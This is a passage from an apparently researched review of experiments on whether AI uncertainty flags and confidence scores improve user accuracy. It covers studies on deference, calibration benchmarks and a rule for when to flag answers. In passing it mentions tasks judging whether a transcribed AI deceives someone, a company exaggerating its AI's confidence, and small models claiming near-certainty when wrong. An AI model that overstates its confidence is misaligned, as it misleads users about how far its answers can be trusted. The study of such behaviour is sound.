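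The main reason seems to be that people overrated their own information. Of the statements that participants said were certainly false, 29% were true. Agarwal and colleagues estimate that correcting this overconfidence would raise accuracy by 1.7 percentage points, while correcting how much weight people gave the AI's probability would raise it by only 0.1. These estimates depend on further assumptions about how people combine their own information with the AI's. By contrast, an earlier study by two of the same researchers and others found that radiologists undervalued the AI but weren't overconfident. The researchers suggest that professionals may know their own abilities but distrust outside advice, while amateurs overrate themselves but are more open to it.

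### Why showing the probabilities helped

The curve of V was lowest near the middle and rose towards both ends. A curve is convex if a straight line between any two of its points never passes below it, and the researchers found no evidence that V was not convex. If V is convex, giving people the AI's separate probabilities is at least as good as giving them an average.

Suppose the AI rates half of a set of statements at 24% and the other half at 81%. On the estimated curve, people who see these ratings are right 73% of the time on the first half and 79% on the second, or 76% overall. If they instead see the average, 52.5%, for every statement, they are right about 63% of the time.

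In this task, the benefit of showing precise probabilities outweighed the loss of effort. Participants spent about 40% less time on a statement when the AI was certain it was true than when the AI gave it a 50% chance. If effort had fallen further, or had mattered more, V might have fallen as the AI's probability approached 0% or 100%, and hiding some of the AI's confidence would have been better.

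The researchers then used the curve to choose five policies. In September 2024, they tested them on 2,000 new people, each of whom checked eight statements under each policy.

| Policy | Predicted accuracy | Measured accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| AI decides when confident; people decide the rest and see its probability | 75.1% | 74.9% |
| AI decides when confident; people decide the rest and see only the average probability for that group | 74.8% | 74.7% |
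| People decide everything and see the AI's probability | 73.5% | 72.3% |
| People decide everything and see one of three probabilities | 73.2% | 72.5% |
| People decide everything and know only the share of all statements that are true | 67.3% | 68.9% |

The predictions were all within 1.6 points of the results, which is good support for the method, since people had never seen four of these policies when the researchers made the predictions. The largest error was for people without the AI's help, who did better than predicted, probably because statements the AI is confident about are also slightly easier for people. The simple version of the method doesn't account for this.

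Letting people decide the uncertain cases raised accuracy by 1.6 points compared with letting the AI decide everything. But showing them the AI's exact probability on those cases added only 0.2 points, a difference that could easily be chance.

### Flagging confidence as well as doubt

The policy with three probabilities is closest to a flag. Agarwal and colleagues call it "Stoplight" because it in effect sorts statements into likely false, uncertain and likely true. Participants saw 24%, 57% or 81% rather than colours or words. They did as well as people who saw exact probabilities, so a flag may not need much detail.

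Nearly all the benefit came from the confident signals. On statements the AI rated likely false, people were right about 61% of the time without its help and 73% with the signal. On those it rated likely true, accuracy rose from about 74% to 78%. On those it rated uncertain, accuracy was about 64% either way, so the uncertainty signal did little to help people who had to work out the answer themselves.

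This suggests marking the answers an AI is sure of, as well as those it doubts. A mark of confidence raises deference, so under the gain formula it helps when the AI is more accurate than the user's fallback. If the AI is right on 90% of the marked answers, the fallback is right on 60% of them, and the mark raises deference from 50% to 70%, accuracy rises by six points. That is a larger gain than the doubt flag produced on middling questions in the earlier example.

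Flags of doubt could still be useful in a chatbot. In the fact-checking experiment, the comparison group saw nothing from the AI about individual statements, but the electrician sees the assistant's full answer, which may persuade her unless it is flagged as uncertain. The experiment's participants also tended to give the AI's confident predictions too little weight. If chatbot users already believe fluent answers too readily, marking some of those answers as reliable could make users defer even more.

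An assistant that flags doubtful answers also signals some confidence in the rest. Suppose an assistant is right 75% of the time and flags a fifth of its answers, and 45% of the flagged answers are right. The unflagged answers are then right 82.5% of the time. A user who understood this would have reason to trust them more, even though the assistant never said it was sure.

A company might be tempted to exaggerate its AI's confidence because people give it too little weight. The researchers calculated what would happen if the AI reported every probability of at least 75% as 100% and every one up to 32% as 0%, and also distorted those in between. With undistorted probabilities, accuracy would be 73.5%. If people took the exaggerated figures just as seriously, it would rise to 74.7%, but once they learned what those figures meant, it would fall to 73.3%.

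Tailoring the policies to different groups of people made little difference. Separate policies for people who did better or worse on the comprehension questions, for example, raised predicted accuracy by at most 0.3 points. This is compatible with the invented example, in which the same flag helps on strong questions and harms on weak ones. All the participants could search the web, so nobody had to rely on a hunch, and the researchers grouped people by their general performance or effort, not by what they knew about each statement.

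In an August 2026 revision, the researchers applied the same curve to GPT-5.6 Sol, a much newer model with web access. Sol alone classified 86.4% of 5,000 sampled statements correctly. The best policy would send 13.9% of the statements to people, down from 45.5% with GPT-4o, and would raise accuracy only to 86.7%. If people decided every statement after seeing Sol's probabilities, accuracy would be 83.0%, worse than Sol alone. As the AI improves, there are fewer bad answers for a flag to catch, and ignoring good answers does more harm. These projections assume that people would treat Sol's probabilities as the 2024 participants treated GPT-4o's, which nobody has tested.

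### What an ideal user could gain

V describes what people actually do with information. Guo, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Explaining and Improving Information Complementarities in Multi-Agent Decision-making*, instead calculate what an ideal user could do with it. They define the value of new information as the improvement it makes possible over the best use of what a person's own decisions already reveal:

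value = R(own decisions and new information) − R(own decisions)

R is the highest average score that anyone could get using the information in brackets. To calculate R, researchers need records of people's decisions, the new information and the correct answers. They don't need to know how people react to the new information.

The method can give a very different answer about where flags help. The assistant that is right on 75% of all its answers is right on 82.5% of the unflagged ones and 45% of the flagged ones, and these rates are now assumed to be the same for strong, middling and weak questions. An ideal user who has no way to check the answers knows these rates and always picks the more reliable source.

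A flag improves this user's accuracy only on middling questions. She would normally defer to the assistant on these, but a flag makes her use her own answer, which raises her accuracy on flagged questions from 45% to 60%. On strong questions, she relies on her own 85% accuracy with or without a flag. On weak questions, she accepts even flagged answers, because the assistant's 45% accuracy on them is still better than her own 25%.

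The ideal user therefore gains nothing from a flag on strong questions, but real users in the fluency account gain ten points, more than on any other kind of question. They were deferring when they shouldn't have been, and the flag corrects some of that mistake. On weak questions, real users lose points because they react to a flag they should ignore.

Guo and colleagues tested whether their measure could predict which of two AIs would help people more. They had 421 Americans estimate the prices of 12 houses, first alone and then with an AI's estimate. Participants saw six features of each house, but the researchers had disguised two of them with meaningless labels and altered scales. One AI used all six features, and the other used only the four that people could understand. They added noise to the first AI's data so that the two AIs were almost equally accurate, with average errors of 14.3%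 and 14.5%.

By their measure, the AI that used all six features could reduce error by 4.6 percentage points beyond the best use of people's own estimates, compared with 2.0 for the other. In practice, it reduced people's error by 6.2 points and the other by 6.0. The ranking was right, but the advantage was much smaller than the measure suggested. (The actual reductions could exceed the calculated ones because people's first estimates were not the best use of what they knew.)

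The difference grew when the AI's explanation also highlighted the features that gave it information people lacked. With the better-informed AI, error then fell by 6.9 points, compared with 5.9 with an ordinary explanation and 6.0 with none. With the other AI, error fell by 5.3 points with highlighting. People may therefore need to know what an AI can add, as well as how accurate it is. A flag reading "I haven't seen your tenancy agreement" might help the electrician more than one reading only "I may be wrong", because she would know what to check.

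In a separate analysis of judgments about faked videos, the AI's predictions alone contained about 65% of the useful information available. People's own judgments contained about 15%, and the judgments they made with the AI's help contained about 30%. As in the fact-checking experiment, people left much of the information in the AI's predictions unused.

*A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) points out that an AI may help novices yet add almost nothing to what an expert knows, and that improving the AI won't help the expert if it only gets better at things she already knows. Weak information can also be useful, because two weak but independent pieces of evidence may together be strong enough to change a decision. Knowing the AI's accuracy isn't enough to tell these cases apart.

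Agarwal and colleagues used a similar ideal benchmark alongside V. They calculated the most accurate classification possible from each participant's stated probability and the AI's. This ideal combination was right 75.3% of the time, compared with 73.3% for people who saw the AI's probabilities. The best policy they tested, which let the AI decide the cases where it was confident, reached 74.9%. On that task, a more elaborate way of combining the two probabilities could therefore add only about 0.4 percentage points.

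A company choosing where to put flags can use the ideal-user calculation as an easy way to find answers where a flag contains information that users lack. The calculation can't show whether users will use that information well, and it misses flags that merely stop people from making a mistake. Measuring V captures both effects but assumes that wording makes no difference. In the experiment by Zhou and colleagues, changing a few words had a very large effect on whether people relied on an AI, so the company would have to measure V again with the flag worded as its users would see it.

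## What users do when an AI marks its answer as uncertain

A flag can make people defer less without making them more accurate. An experiment on flags therefore needs to measure whether people deferred less, whether they rejected more wrong answers than right ones, and whether they ended up with more correct answers. Accuracy can rise even when people reject right and wrong answers equally often, if their own answers are correct more often than the AI's.

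### Confidence scores on predictions

Before chatbots were common, researchers tested numerical flags. Zhang, Liao and Bellamy (2020), in *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration*, asked 72 people to guess from census records whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year. Participants saw eight facts about each person, such as age and occupation, made a guess, and then chose between their guess and an AI's. Half of them also saw an accurate score for how often the AI was right about similar people, such as nine times out of ten. The researchers took equal numbers of cases from five bands of AI confidence between 50% and 100%, so participants saw more cases where the AI was unsure than they would have in a random sample.

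People who saw the scores chose the AI's guess more often overall, mainly because they followed it more when its confidence was above 80%. Between 50% and 80%, the scores made little difference, although people seemed to follow the AI slightly less when its confidence was under 60%. The effect was similar for participants who couldn't see the AI's guess when deciding whether to use it. The scores did more to increase reliance on high-confidence guesses than to reduce reliance on low-confidence ones, much like the three-level signals in the fact-checking experiment by Agarwal and colleagues.

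Showing the AI's confidence score didn't change final accuracy. On their own, participants were right 65% of the time and the AI 75%, and the AI was more accurate at every level of confidence. When the AI was unsure, participants usually found the case hard too, so their own guesses were no better. Even where the AI's score was only 55%, participants would have needed to be right more than 55% of the time to gain by rejecting its guesses. When the AI was confident, participants had usually given the same answer already, so there were few mistakes the score could help them correct.

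Zhang and colleagues also tried giving people an advantage over the AI. They withheld the most useful fact, marital status, from one version of the AI, and told half the participants that they had this fact and the AI didn't. This made no reliable difference to how often participants chose the AI's guess. But the weaker AI was still right 83% of the time on ordinary cases, compared with the full version's 84%, so participants had little reason to treat it differently. With only nine people in each of the eight combinations of conditions, the experiment may also have been too small to detect a modest improvement in accuracy.

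### Doubt in words

Words can change deference much more than those scores did. *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) reports that 96% of people relied on an answer that began "I am certain it's", 52% on "I'm pretty sure it's", and 4% on "I'm not sure, maybe it's". The percentages are all multiples of four, which suggests about 25 people judged each phrase. Like the results of the similar quiz game that Zhou and colleagues ran, these figures show that people defer less when an AI expresses doubt, but not whether they then give better answers.

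Sunnie Kim and colleagues tested such phrases in *"I'm Not Sure, But..."* (2024), but later papers describe the results differently. *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (Villavicencio, Pan and Wang, 2026) says that "I'm not sure, but" reduced reliance on wrong answers, and that an impersonal version, "there is an uncertainty, but", was less effective. *Referential Uncertainty in Human-AI Collaboration* (Poelitz, Doshi-Velez and Lindley, 2026) says that hedging lowered people's confidence and acceptance without improving accuracy. Both descriptions could be true if people also rejected more right answers. But if they mainly rejected wrong ones, accuracy should have risen, so it isn't safe to cite the experiment as proof that such phrases leave accuracy unchanged.

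Another experiment from the same period found that people did reject good advice along with bad. Bo, Wan and Anderson (2024), in *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, gave 400 people two difficult logic questions from the LSAT, the American law school admission test, and two photographs of jars whose contents they had to count. Participants answered each question, saw advice from GPT-4o and answered again. The advice could be good or bad, at random. One group saw it unchanged, and each of the others saw one of three modified versions:

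- a standing reminder that the AI's answer might need checking;
- highlighting on the words the model was least sure of;
- hints that left people to work out the recommended answer for themselves.

The three changes reduced overreliance, but mostly by making people use the advice less, whether it was good or bad. Only the reminder helped people choose better when to rely on the AI, and only on the logic questions. The hints made people more likely to keep their own right answers, but took considerably longer to read. The highlighting had the least effect, and it was the only uncertainty flag of the three, since the reminder applied to every answer and the hints expressed no doubt.

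In some conditions, people's confidence rose more after they chose wrongly whether to rely on the AI than after they chose correctly. Someone who wrongly rejects a flagged answer may therefore feel no need to look further.

These results come from only two logic questions and two jars, so one odd question could have shifted them considerably. About 100 people got each version of the advice, giving roughly 200 answers per version for each kind of task. Bo and colleagues also deliberately left out questions that people either know or don't, such as how long a landlord has to return a deposit, so their experiment is better evidence about flags on problems that people can reason through.

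### Marking the whole answer, its steps or its words

A chatbot's reply often contains several claims, and only one of them may be doubtful. Villavicencio and colleagues tested whether it helps to show people which parts of an answer are doubtful. They gave eight hard yes-or-no medical questions to 192 Americans who had degrees but didn't work in medicine. Each question came with an answer that GPT-4o mini had written in advance, and four of the eight answers were wrong. Participants could open links in the answer or search the web before deciding.

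A quarter of the participants saw an answer with no uncertainty marks. Another quarter saw a bar with one uncertainty score for the whole answer. A third group saw a diagram that split the answer into a main claim and the arguments for and against it, each with its own score. The last group saw the answer with its doubtful words shaded red.

| Marking | Agreed when AI was right | Agreed when AI was wrong | Final accuracy |
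|---|---|---|---|
| None | 82.7% | 51.7% | 65.7% |
| One score for the answer | 76.6% | 55.1% | 61.7% |
| Scores for reasoning steps | 82.0% | 51.9% | 64.6% |
| Shading on single words | 88.6% | 57.3% | 64.8% |

Shading doubtful words as a warning made people agree with the AI more, raising agreement from 67.4% to 73.0% across right and wrong answers. The increase was almost the same for both, and because half of the answers were wrong, the gains and losses in accuracy cancelled out. If people had responded in the same way to an AI that was right three-quarters of the time, the shading would have raised their accuracy by about three points by making them trust the AI more.

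The shading may have reassured people about everything it left unmarked. It was also a poor guide to which claims were false. The researchers based it on the probability the model gave each word, and a word can get a low probability just because another would fit as well. In a reply about the deposit, the model might split the probability between "return" and "repay", which makes no difference to the electrician, but give a high probability to "14" when the true limit is 30. She would then see red on a harmless word and none on the mistake. Some participants found the shading useful for deciding what to check, while others called it visual noise.

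People who saw the single score agreed less often with right answers and more often with wrong ones than people who saw no marks. This was the opposite of what was intended, but the differences were small enough to be due to chance. The scores came from asking the model how sure it was, and the researchers chose not to correct its overconfidence because they wanted the scores to resemble those of real systems. Better-calibrated scores might have worked better.

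None of the differences in accuracy was statistically reliable, but the experiment could not have detected small ones. Each group gave 384 answers, so the difference in accuracy between any two groups has a margin of error of about seven percentage points, even if every answer counts as independent. A flag that raised accuracy by three or four points would probably have gone undetected.

The marks made people slightly less confident in their own answers but no more accurate. On a five-point scale, average confidence was 4.25 without marks, 4.09 with a single score and 3.96 with scores for the reasoning steps. Participants gave no answer before seeing the AI's, so the experiment couldn't measure how many of them changed their minds.

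### Showing the AI's second choice

An AI can also signal doubt by offering two answers. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* tested this on the questions GPT-5 mini was least confident about. The questions ranged from reading comprehension and graduate-level science to judging whether an AI in a transcript was behaving suspiciously. People saw the model's two most likely answers, each with a short explanation, and then gave their own. The main analysis covers 122 questions, and the model's first choice was right on 46 of them.

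When the model was right, people who saw its two answers were right 60.9% of the time, compared with 43.5% for people without help. When it was wrong, the figures were 24.6% and 19.3%, a difference that was not statistically significant. Overall, accuracy was 38.3% with the answers and 28.4% without them. The model's own accuracy was 37.7%, slightly below that of the people who saw its answers.

When the model's suggestions were wrong, people's accuracy if anything rose. The paper treats this gain, which was smaller than the gain when the model was right, as evidence of overreliance, but accuracy should have fallen if wrong suggestions had mainly misled people. The model was wrong on most of the 122 questions, so the smaller gain accounts for about a third of the overall improvement. A rough calculation from the reported significance levels suggests that the difference between the two gains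 could be due to chance.

These results show the combined effect of the answers, the explanations and any hint of doubt, because the comparison group saw nothing from the AI. To find out what the second answer adds, researchers would need another group that saw only the first. The second answer may add less than hoped, because participants tended to fix on the first suggestion and discount the second, even when the second was right. The suggestions helped most when they made checking easier, such as by giving people a specific idea to look for in a long text. When the suggestions were wrong and checking was tedious, some people used them as a shortcut.

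The same study tried a more direct kind of flag. The model divided each question into parts and marked the uncertain ones in orange, and people had to answer those themselves. The model then combined all the parts into a final answer. When the model's original answer had been right, the final answer was right 35.8% of the time, less often than people working alone. When the original answer had been wrong, the final answer was right 20.5% of the time, about the same as people working alone.

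The method did poorly partly because the model sometimes divided questions into the wrong parts. For a conversation in which an AI might be deceiving someone about gardening, the parts people judged covered the gardening but not the deception. The final answers in such cases were always wrong. On reading comprehension, where the parts fitted the question better, the method did better than people working alone. The poor overall result is therefore weak evidence against marking doubtful parts.

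A related method is to give people arguments for both answers. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, had 192 people answer difficult two-option questions in conversation with a version of GPT-4 that was right on 75% of them. Half first read the model's arguments for each answer, which improved their accuracy on questions the model got wrong but gave no overall advantage. The most likely reason is that the arguments for the wrong answer also misled them on some questions the model got right.

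### Doubt in the right places

The strongest result in favour of flagging uncertainty comes from an experiment by Poelitz and colleagues, who put flags on answers they knew to be wrong. They used recordings of a puzzle game in which a person describes a piece and an AI finds and places it. The person sees the finished pattern, and the AI sees the 24 available pieces. The 210 participants in the new study took the person's point of view, read the AI's message after a move, and judged whether it had chosen the right piece.

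With the AI's ordinary messages, people accepted 78% of wrong moves and couldn't tell them from right ones. These messages were often vague, and sometimes only repeated the description the AI had been given. Other participants, who saw messages that described the chosen piece precisely and expressed doubt on wrong moves, accepted 36% of wrong moves and 74% of right ones. If half the moves were right, people would have judged about 69% of moves correctly with the precise messages, compared with 50% with the ordinary ones.

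Part of this improvement came from the AI's descriptions of what it had done rather than from its expressions of uncertainty. If the AI writes that it has placed a blue spiral and the person asked for a pink one, the person can see the mistake without a flag. Similarly, the assistant could help the electrician by stating which kind of tenancy its answer about the deposit assumes, so that she can check it against her contract.

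A working AI can't reliably identify which of its moves are wrong. When the researchers placed expressions of doubt according to the model's own uncertainty, they flagged many right moves and missed many wrong ones. This uncertainty scored only about 55% at separating wrong moves from right ones, on a measure where guessing scores 50%. People still took notice of the flags, but their decisions did not improve, and the flags could do more harm than good.

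The game also makes misunderstandings unusually easy to fix, because the person knows which piece they meant and can describe it again. The electrician can rephrase her question if the assistant misreads it, but that won't help if the assistant understands her and is wrong about the law. Participants were judging recordings, so they never corrected the AI themselves or saw whether a correction improved how the puzzle turned out.

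### Whether people check, and whether checking helps

If a flag sends people to a search engine, its value depends on what they find there. In the medical experiment, however, people who saw scores for the reasoning steps opened links on 31.8% of questions, compared with 55.7% for people who saw no marks, and searched the web on 24.7%, compared with 34.2%. Villavicencio and colleagues suggest that people treated the diagram as a check in itself and felt less need to look elsewhere.

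The drop in searching may have done less harm than those figures suggest. People who saw the diagram searched on 33.9% of questions where the AI was wrong and 15.7% of those where it was right, while people without marks showed no reliable difference. The diagram therefore seems to have reduced searching mainly when the AI was right, which would be a sensible way to save effort. (The figures for links are less helpful because the rates for right and wrong answers, 11.8% and 20.4%, can't be reconciled with the overall rate of 31.8%.) But people with the diagram caught no more mistakes, agreeing with 51.9% of the wrong answers, compared with 51.7% for people without it.

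Searching itself may not have helped much. When the AI was wrong and its answers were unmarked, people with a search engine got only about 48% of the questions right, no better than guessing on a yes-or-no question. One participant who reported checking everything carefully and feeling very confident was right half the time. This was a severe test, because the researchers chose questions that a search engine can't easily answer. But it shows that a check can be far less reliable than the 80% used in the earlier calculation. That figure might be realistic for checking a deposit rule on an official website.

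Checking an AI's answer can make people more confident in it even when it is wrong. In their second study, Recchia and colleagues gave people long answers written by GPT-4 and let them research the claims online. One group also received advice from the model on how to check its answers. After their research, both groups were more confident in the model's answers, including the wrong ones.

Recchia and colleagues relate this to confirmation bias, the tendency to favour information that supports what you already believe. Participants knew that the model was usually right, so they were already inclined to believe it. If the electrician searches for "landlord 14 days deposit", she may find a page that mentions 14 days in another connection and take it as confirmation. Searching for how long landlords have to return deposits would be a fairer test, because it doesn't assume the answer. A flag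 could suggest a search like that, though in this study the model's advice on how to check its answers didn't prevent the rise in confidence.

Higher confidence doesn't necessarily mean people gave more wrong answers. Looking up an answer might strengthen belief in right answers more than in wrong ones, which would make people better at telling them apart. But a flag helps only if people notice when a check has failed. If they find nothing useful and still feel reassured, the flag has made them more confident in the same wrong answer.

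### Flags for people who know the subject

Neither account of deference shows how an uncertainty flag would affect someone who knows the subject well. The medical experiment can't show this because it excluded people with medical jobs and used questions that few laypeople could answer. The study of the model's second choice also recruited only laypeople, and experts might respond very differently, according to the paper.

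*Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) reports that people who felt more confident before seeing the AI's answer were less likely to adopt a conflicting one. Each extra point of confidence lowered the odds of switching by about 42%, so someone who would switch half the time at one level of confidence would switch about 37% of the time at the next. Participants were right only 49.8% of the time after seeing the AI's answer, although the researchers had told them the AI was right about 76% of the time. Most would have done better by copying the AI, so some of their confidence must have been misplaced. A flag that led them to rely on their own answers could have done harm, even where they felt sure.

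Recchia and colleagues reanalyzed an older experiment in which people who talked to a language model answered difficult questions better than either did alone. They found that on factual questions, people who exchanged more than one message with the model were less likely to be right. They suggest that participants answered what they knew and deferred to the model on the rest, rather than catching its mistakes by questioning it. That would fit the weakness account. It would also mean that flagging uncertainty on questions people could already answer would have changed little, because they weren't deferring on those. But people may also have exchanged more messages because a question was harder.

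An experiment that measured users' competence beforehand could show whether a flag helps some people while harming others. In this invented example, the AI is right on 45% of its flagged answers, and a flag lowers everyone's deference from 50% to 30%. Half of the users know the subject well and would be right 85% of the time on their own, while the other half would be right 25% of the time. The last column uses the same sample-size formula as the proposed experiment.

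| Users | Accuracy without flag | Accuracy with flag | Answers needed with and without the flag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong | 65% | 73% | about 520 each |
| Weak | 35% | 31% | about 2,160 each |
| Both together | 50% | 52% | about 9,800 each |

The flag helps strong users by eight points and hurts weak users by four, so the average rises by only two. A study that looked only at the average would need nearly 20,000 answers to detect the effect reliably. With a few hundred answers per group, it would probably report that the flag made no difference. Some flags with disappointing results could therefore be useful, but confirming this would require analyzing strong and weak users separately. Even then, a small study might find only the benefit to strong users, because the harm to weak users is harder to detect.

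Researchers would also need to compare how often more and less knowledgeable users accept right and wrong answers, with and without the flag. If more knowledgeable users reject only the wrong flagged answers, while less knowledgeable users reject right and wrong ones equally often, knowledge makes the flag useful. If both groups reject right and wrong flagged answers equally often, the more knowledgeable users gain only because their own answers are better.

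Researchers should also record what each person did instead of deferring. Zhang et al. and Villavicencio et al. required participants to choose an answer, so no one could respond to a flag by leaving the question open. Leaving it open may be the best response for a user who has only a hunch and for whom a mistake would have serious consequences. Researchers who require an answer would count her as someone the flag failed to help.

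## Setting and testing a rule for when to flag

A company that runs the electrician's assistant can turn the gain formula into a rule for single answers: flag an answer when what the user would do instead is more likely to be right. To apply the rule and find out whether it works, the company has to:

1. get an estimate of how likely each answer is to be right;
2. check that estimate on the questions its users actually ask;
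3. estimate how well the user would do without the assistant;
4. find out what the user can do instead of deferring;
5. set a threshold that reflects the cost of a mistake;
6. try the flags on a small group;
7. show them to a random half of users and compare the two halves.

### The threshold

Let c be the chance that the AI's answer is right and h the chance that the user's fallback is. As before, a right answer earns 1 point and a wrong one costs L. Checking also takes time, which is worth k points. Deferring then earns c − L(1 − c) on average and the fallback earns h − L(1 − h) − k, so the fallback is better when:

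c < h − k / (1 + L)

For someone who would decline to answer instead, the threshold is still L / (1 + L). The figures in this table are invented.

| Question | What the user does instead | h | L | k | Flag if c is below |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deposit | Uses a hunch | 25% | 1 | 0 | 25% |
| Deposit | Leaves the question open | – | 1 | – | 50% |
| Deposit | Opens the official rule | 80% | 1 | 0.1 | 75% |
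| Cable, electrician | Uses her own figure | 95% | 9 | 0 | 95% |
| Cable, apprentice | Waits for the electrician | – | 9 | – | 90% |

If the assistant has a 60% chance of being right about the deposit, the company should flag the answer for someone who will check the official rule, but not for someone who will rely on a hunch instead.

At the 95% threshold, the company would flag nearly every cable answer the electrician sees. If the weakness account is right, she rarely defers on cables, so most of those flags would change nothing. The company also needs to estimate how many people each flag would stop from deferring, and flag only the answers where the expected gain is largest.

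### Sources of confidence

The company can combine the probabilities that a model gives to each token (a word or part of a word) into a score for the whole answer. According to *I-CALM* (2026), such scores depend on the rule for combining the probabilities, and the wording and length of the answer can distort them. A company that rents its model may not have the probabilities, because commercial providers often withhold them.

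Another method is to ask the model how sure it is. *Probability is Not Enough* (2026) describes three versions: asking for a single number, asking for two candidate answers with a probability for each, and asking for probabilities that add up to 100% across all the candidates. The single number is the easiest to read, but it tends to favour the answer the model has already settled on. For small models, stated confidence is a worse guide than token probabilities. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) reports that models with three to nine billion parameters state nearly the maximum confidence more than 90% of the time, whether they are right or wrong.

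The company can also ask the model the same question several times and check how often the answers agree. In *Generalization of Fine-Tuned Uncertainty Communication and Metacognition in Large Language Models* (2025), a second model grouped short answers that meant the same thing, and the confidence score was based on how often the most common answer appeared. If seven of ten replies gave the landlord 14 days, the score would be 70%. A wrong answer can still score highly, because a model that has learned a wrong rule may repeat it every time.

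Researchers disagree about which source is best. The 2025 paper cites work in which agreement between replies was often better calibrated than the model's stated confidence. But *How Uncertainty Estimation Scales with Sampling in Reasoning Models* (2026) found that agreement did worse than stated confidence in models that reason at length before answering. Combining both signals from two replies worked better than using either one alone from many more replies. *Same Answer, Different Confidence* (2026) adds that which source looks better can depend on how researchers measure it, even for the same answers, so the company will have to run its own comparison.

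To check stated confidence against accuracy, the company could have experts mark the answers to a sample of real questions, grouped by confidence. If 140 of 200 answers with a stated confidence of 90% turn out to be right, the company should treat that 90% as 70%, give or take six points. It should do this separately for each subject, because answers with the same stated confidence may be right more often in one subject, such as wiring, than in another, such as tenancy.

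The company also needs to know whether the scores rank right answers above wrong ones, because this correction can't help if both get the same scores. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra choose 100 open conjectures in geometry that it rated itself at least 50% likely to settle. They dropped 13 after an audit. Among the other 87, a conjecture that the model settled had a higher estimate than one it didn't about 71% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. That is a useful signal, especially as the model had already left out problems it thought it was unlikely to settle, but flagging based on these estimates would still misplace many flags.

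### How well current models admit doubt

In *ConfidenceBench* (2026), ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues asked 15 models 200 private four-option questions and had them state the probability that each answer was right. They graded the models by Brier score, the average squared gap between the stated probability and the result (1 for right, 0 for wrong), so lower is better. A model that guessed at random and gave each answer a 25% probability would score about 0.1875, and one that always claimed to be certain would score its error rate.

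The two best models, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, scored 0.103, about the same as a human volunteer with internet access and a minute per question (0.105). Five of the 15 models did worse than honest guessing. The worst was Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite at 0.367, although it was one of the newer Google models in the test.

The Brier score rewards accuracy as well as calibration, so a low score doesn't by itself show that a model's confidence is lower when it is wrong. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview was right 82.7% of the time. If it had stated 82.7% confidence on every question, it would have been perfectly calibrated and scored 0.143, but its confidence would have been useless for deciding which answers to flag. Its actual score was better than 0.143, so its confidence must have separated right answers from wrong ones to some extent.

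Models also differ in how readily they decline to answer. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, launched in October 2026, tests factual recall in fields such as law and health. Its net score is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones. Claude Fable 5.1 had the most right answers, 68%, and a net score of 46, so it must have been wrong on about 22% and declined or partly answered only about 10%. Gemini 4 Carbon had a net score of 54 and gave wrong answers on 11% of the questions it didn't get right. That works out to about 59% right and 5% wrong, with the rest declined or partly answered.

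These two models would need different treatment. The first makes many confident mistakes for the company to find and flag. The second would not fully answer more than a third of such questions, and what users do next would matter more than any flag. The proportions would probably differ for an electrician's questions.

*PhantomBench* (2026) cites an earlier benchmark in which training models to reason made them less likely to decline questions they couldn't answer, so the company can't assume that a model that reasons better will express doubt more readily. The paper also reports that a model's behaviour on things that don't exist is a good predictor of its behaviour on rare ones. The company could therefore ask its assistant about an invented deposit scheme and see whether it makes up the rules.

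### What badly placed confidence does

In *Too Sure for Our Own Good*, Fregosi, Vicente and colleagues (2026) tested what happens when confidence scores are wrong. They gave 184 people 20 logic puzzles with five options each. Participants answered each puzzle, saw a scripted AI's advice, labelled high, medium or low confidence, and could then change their answer. The AI was right on half the puzzles, while people working alone in an earlier pilot were right on about 26%.

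The confidence label matched the advice on eight puzzles, meaning that right advice was labelled high confidence or wrong advice was labelled low confidence. The label was reversed on seven puzzles and medium on the other five. Participants' accuracy rose by 20 percentage points where the label matched the advice and by 2 points where it didn't.

Fregosi and colleagues also report, as ratios, how often people kept or gave up their first answers. If the ratios are simple odds, they convert to these percentages.

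| | High-confidence label | Low-confidence label |
|---|---|---|
| AI right: wrong first answers corrected | 65% | 14% |
| AI wrong: right first answers abandoned | 32% | 12% |

Changing the label from high to low saved about 20 of every 100 right answers that wrong advice put at risk, but prevented about 51 of every 100 corrections. For people who are right only 26% of the time, a low label would therefore help only if the AI were right on fewer than about 12% of the answers labeled low. If people who were right 85% of the time reacted in the same way, the label would help them whenever the AI was right on fewer than almost 70% of those answers. Both figures assume that people's mistakes are unrelated to the AI's, and that nobody switches from one wrong answer to another answer of their own. The simple rule would set these thresholds at 26% and 85%, so the company should adjust its threshold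 once it has seen how its own users react.

Everyone saw the same puzzles in the same order with the same labels, so a few unusual puzzles could account for much of the difference. Fregosi and colleagues acknowledge this, and that they didn't take people's reasoning ability into account. Because every participant saw both good and bad labels, the experiment can't show how people would treat an assistant whose labels were nearly always right. People might learn to give those labels more weight.

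### Finding out where a user is weak

The most direct way to learn what a user knows is to ask. The assistant could ask the electrician what size of cable she had in mind, and how sure she was, before giving its own figure. Her reply would also show whether she and the assistant disagree. But users would have to put effort into answering first, and many people open a chatbot to avoid that effort. The company could have the assistant ask only when a mistake would have serious consequences.

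Using past performance to decide when to flag is less trouble for the user. It works well in a tutoring program, which marks every answer, but a general assistant seldom learns whether an answer was right, such as whether the landlord had 14 days. Even with marked answers, inferring a user's state of mind is hard. Srinivasan and Thomason tried to predict how much people trusted an AI from records that included whether its advice had been right. The best method's predictions correlated at 0.51 with the trust people reported. No method scored above 0.5 at identifying moments of high or low trust, where 1 means catching every such moment with no false alarms.

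The company could also watch how people work. In *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models*, Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) had 77 people solve a quiz, summarise an article and plan a trip with a chatbot. They planted plausible false information in the chatbot's replies and measured overreliance by how much of this information ended up in people's final work. A browser extension recorded clicks, scrolling, typing, copying and pauses.

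People who adopted little of the false information tended to read the task carefully at the start and edit what they pasted. Those who adopted a lot skipped the task text, copied whole sections and kept going back to the chatbot's replies. Some of them hesitated and asked follow-up questions but still accepted the false information. So a follow-up question is poor evidence that someone has checked an answer, although Potts and Sudhof graded questioning the AI as a sign of skill.

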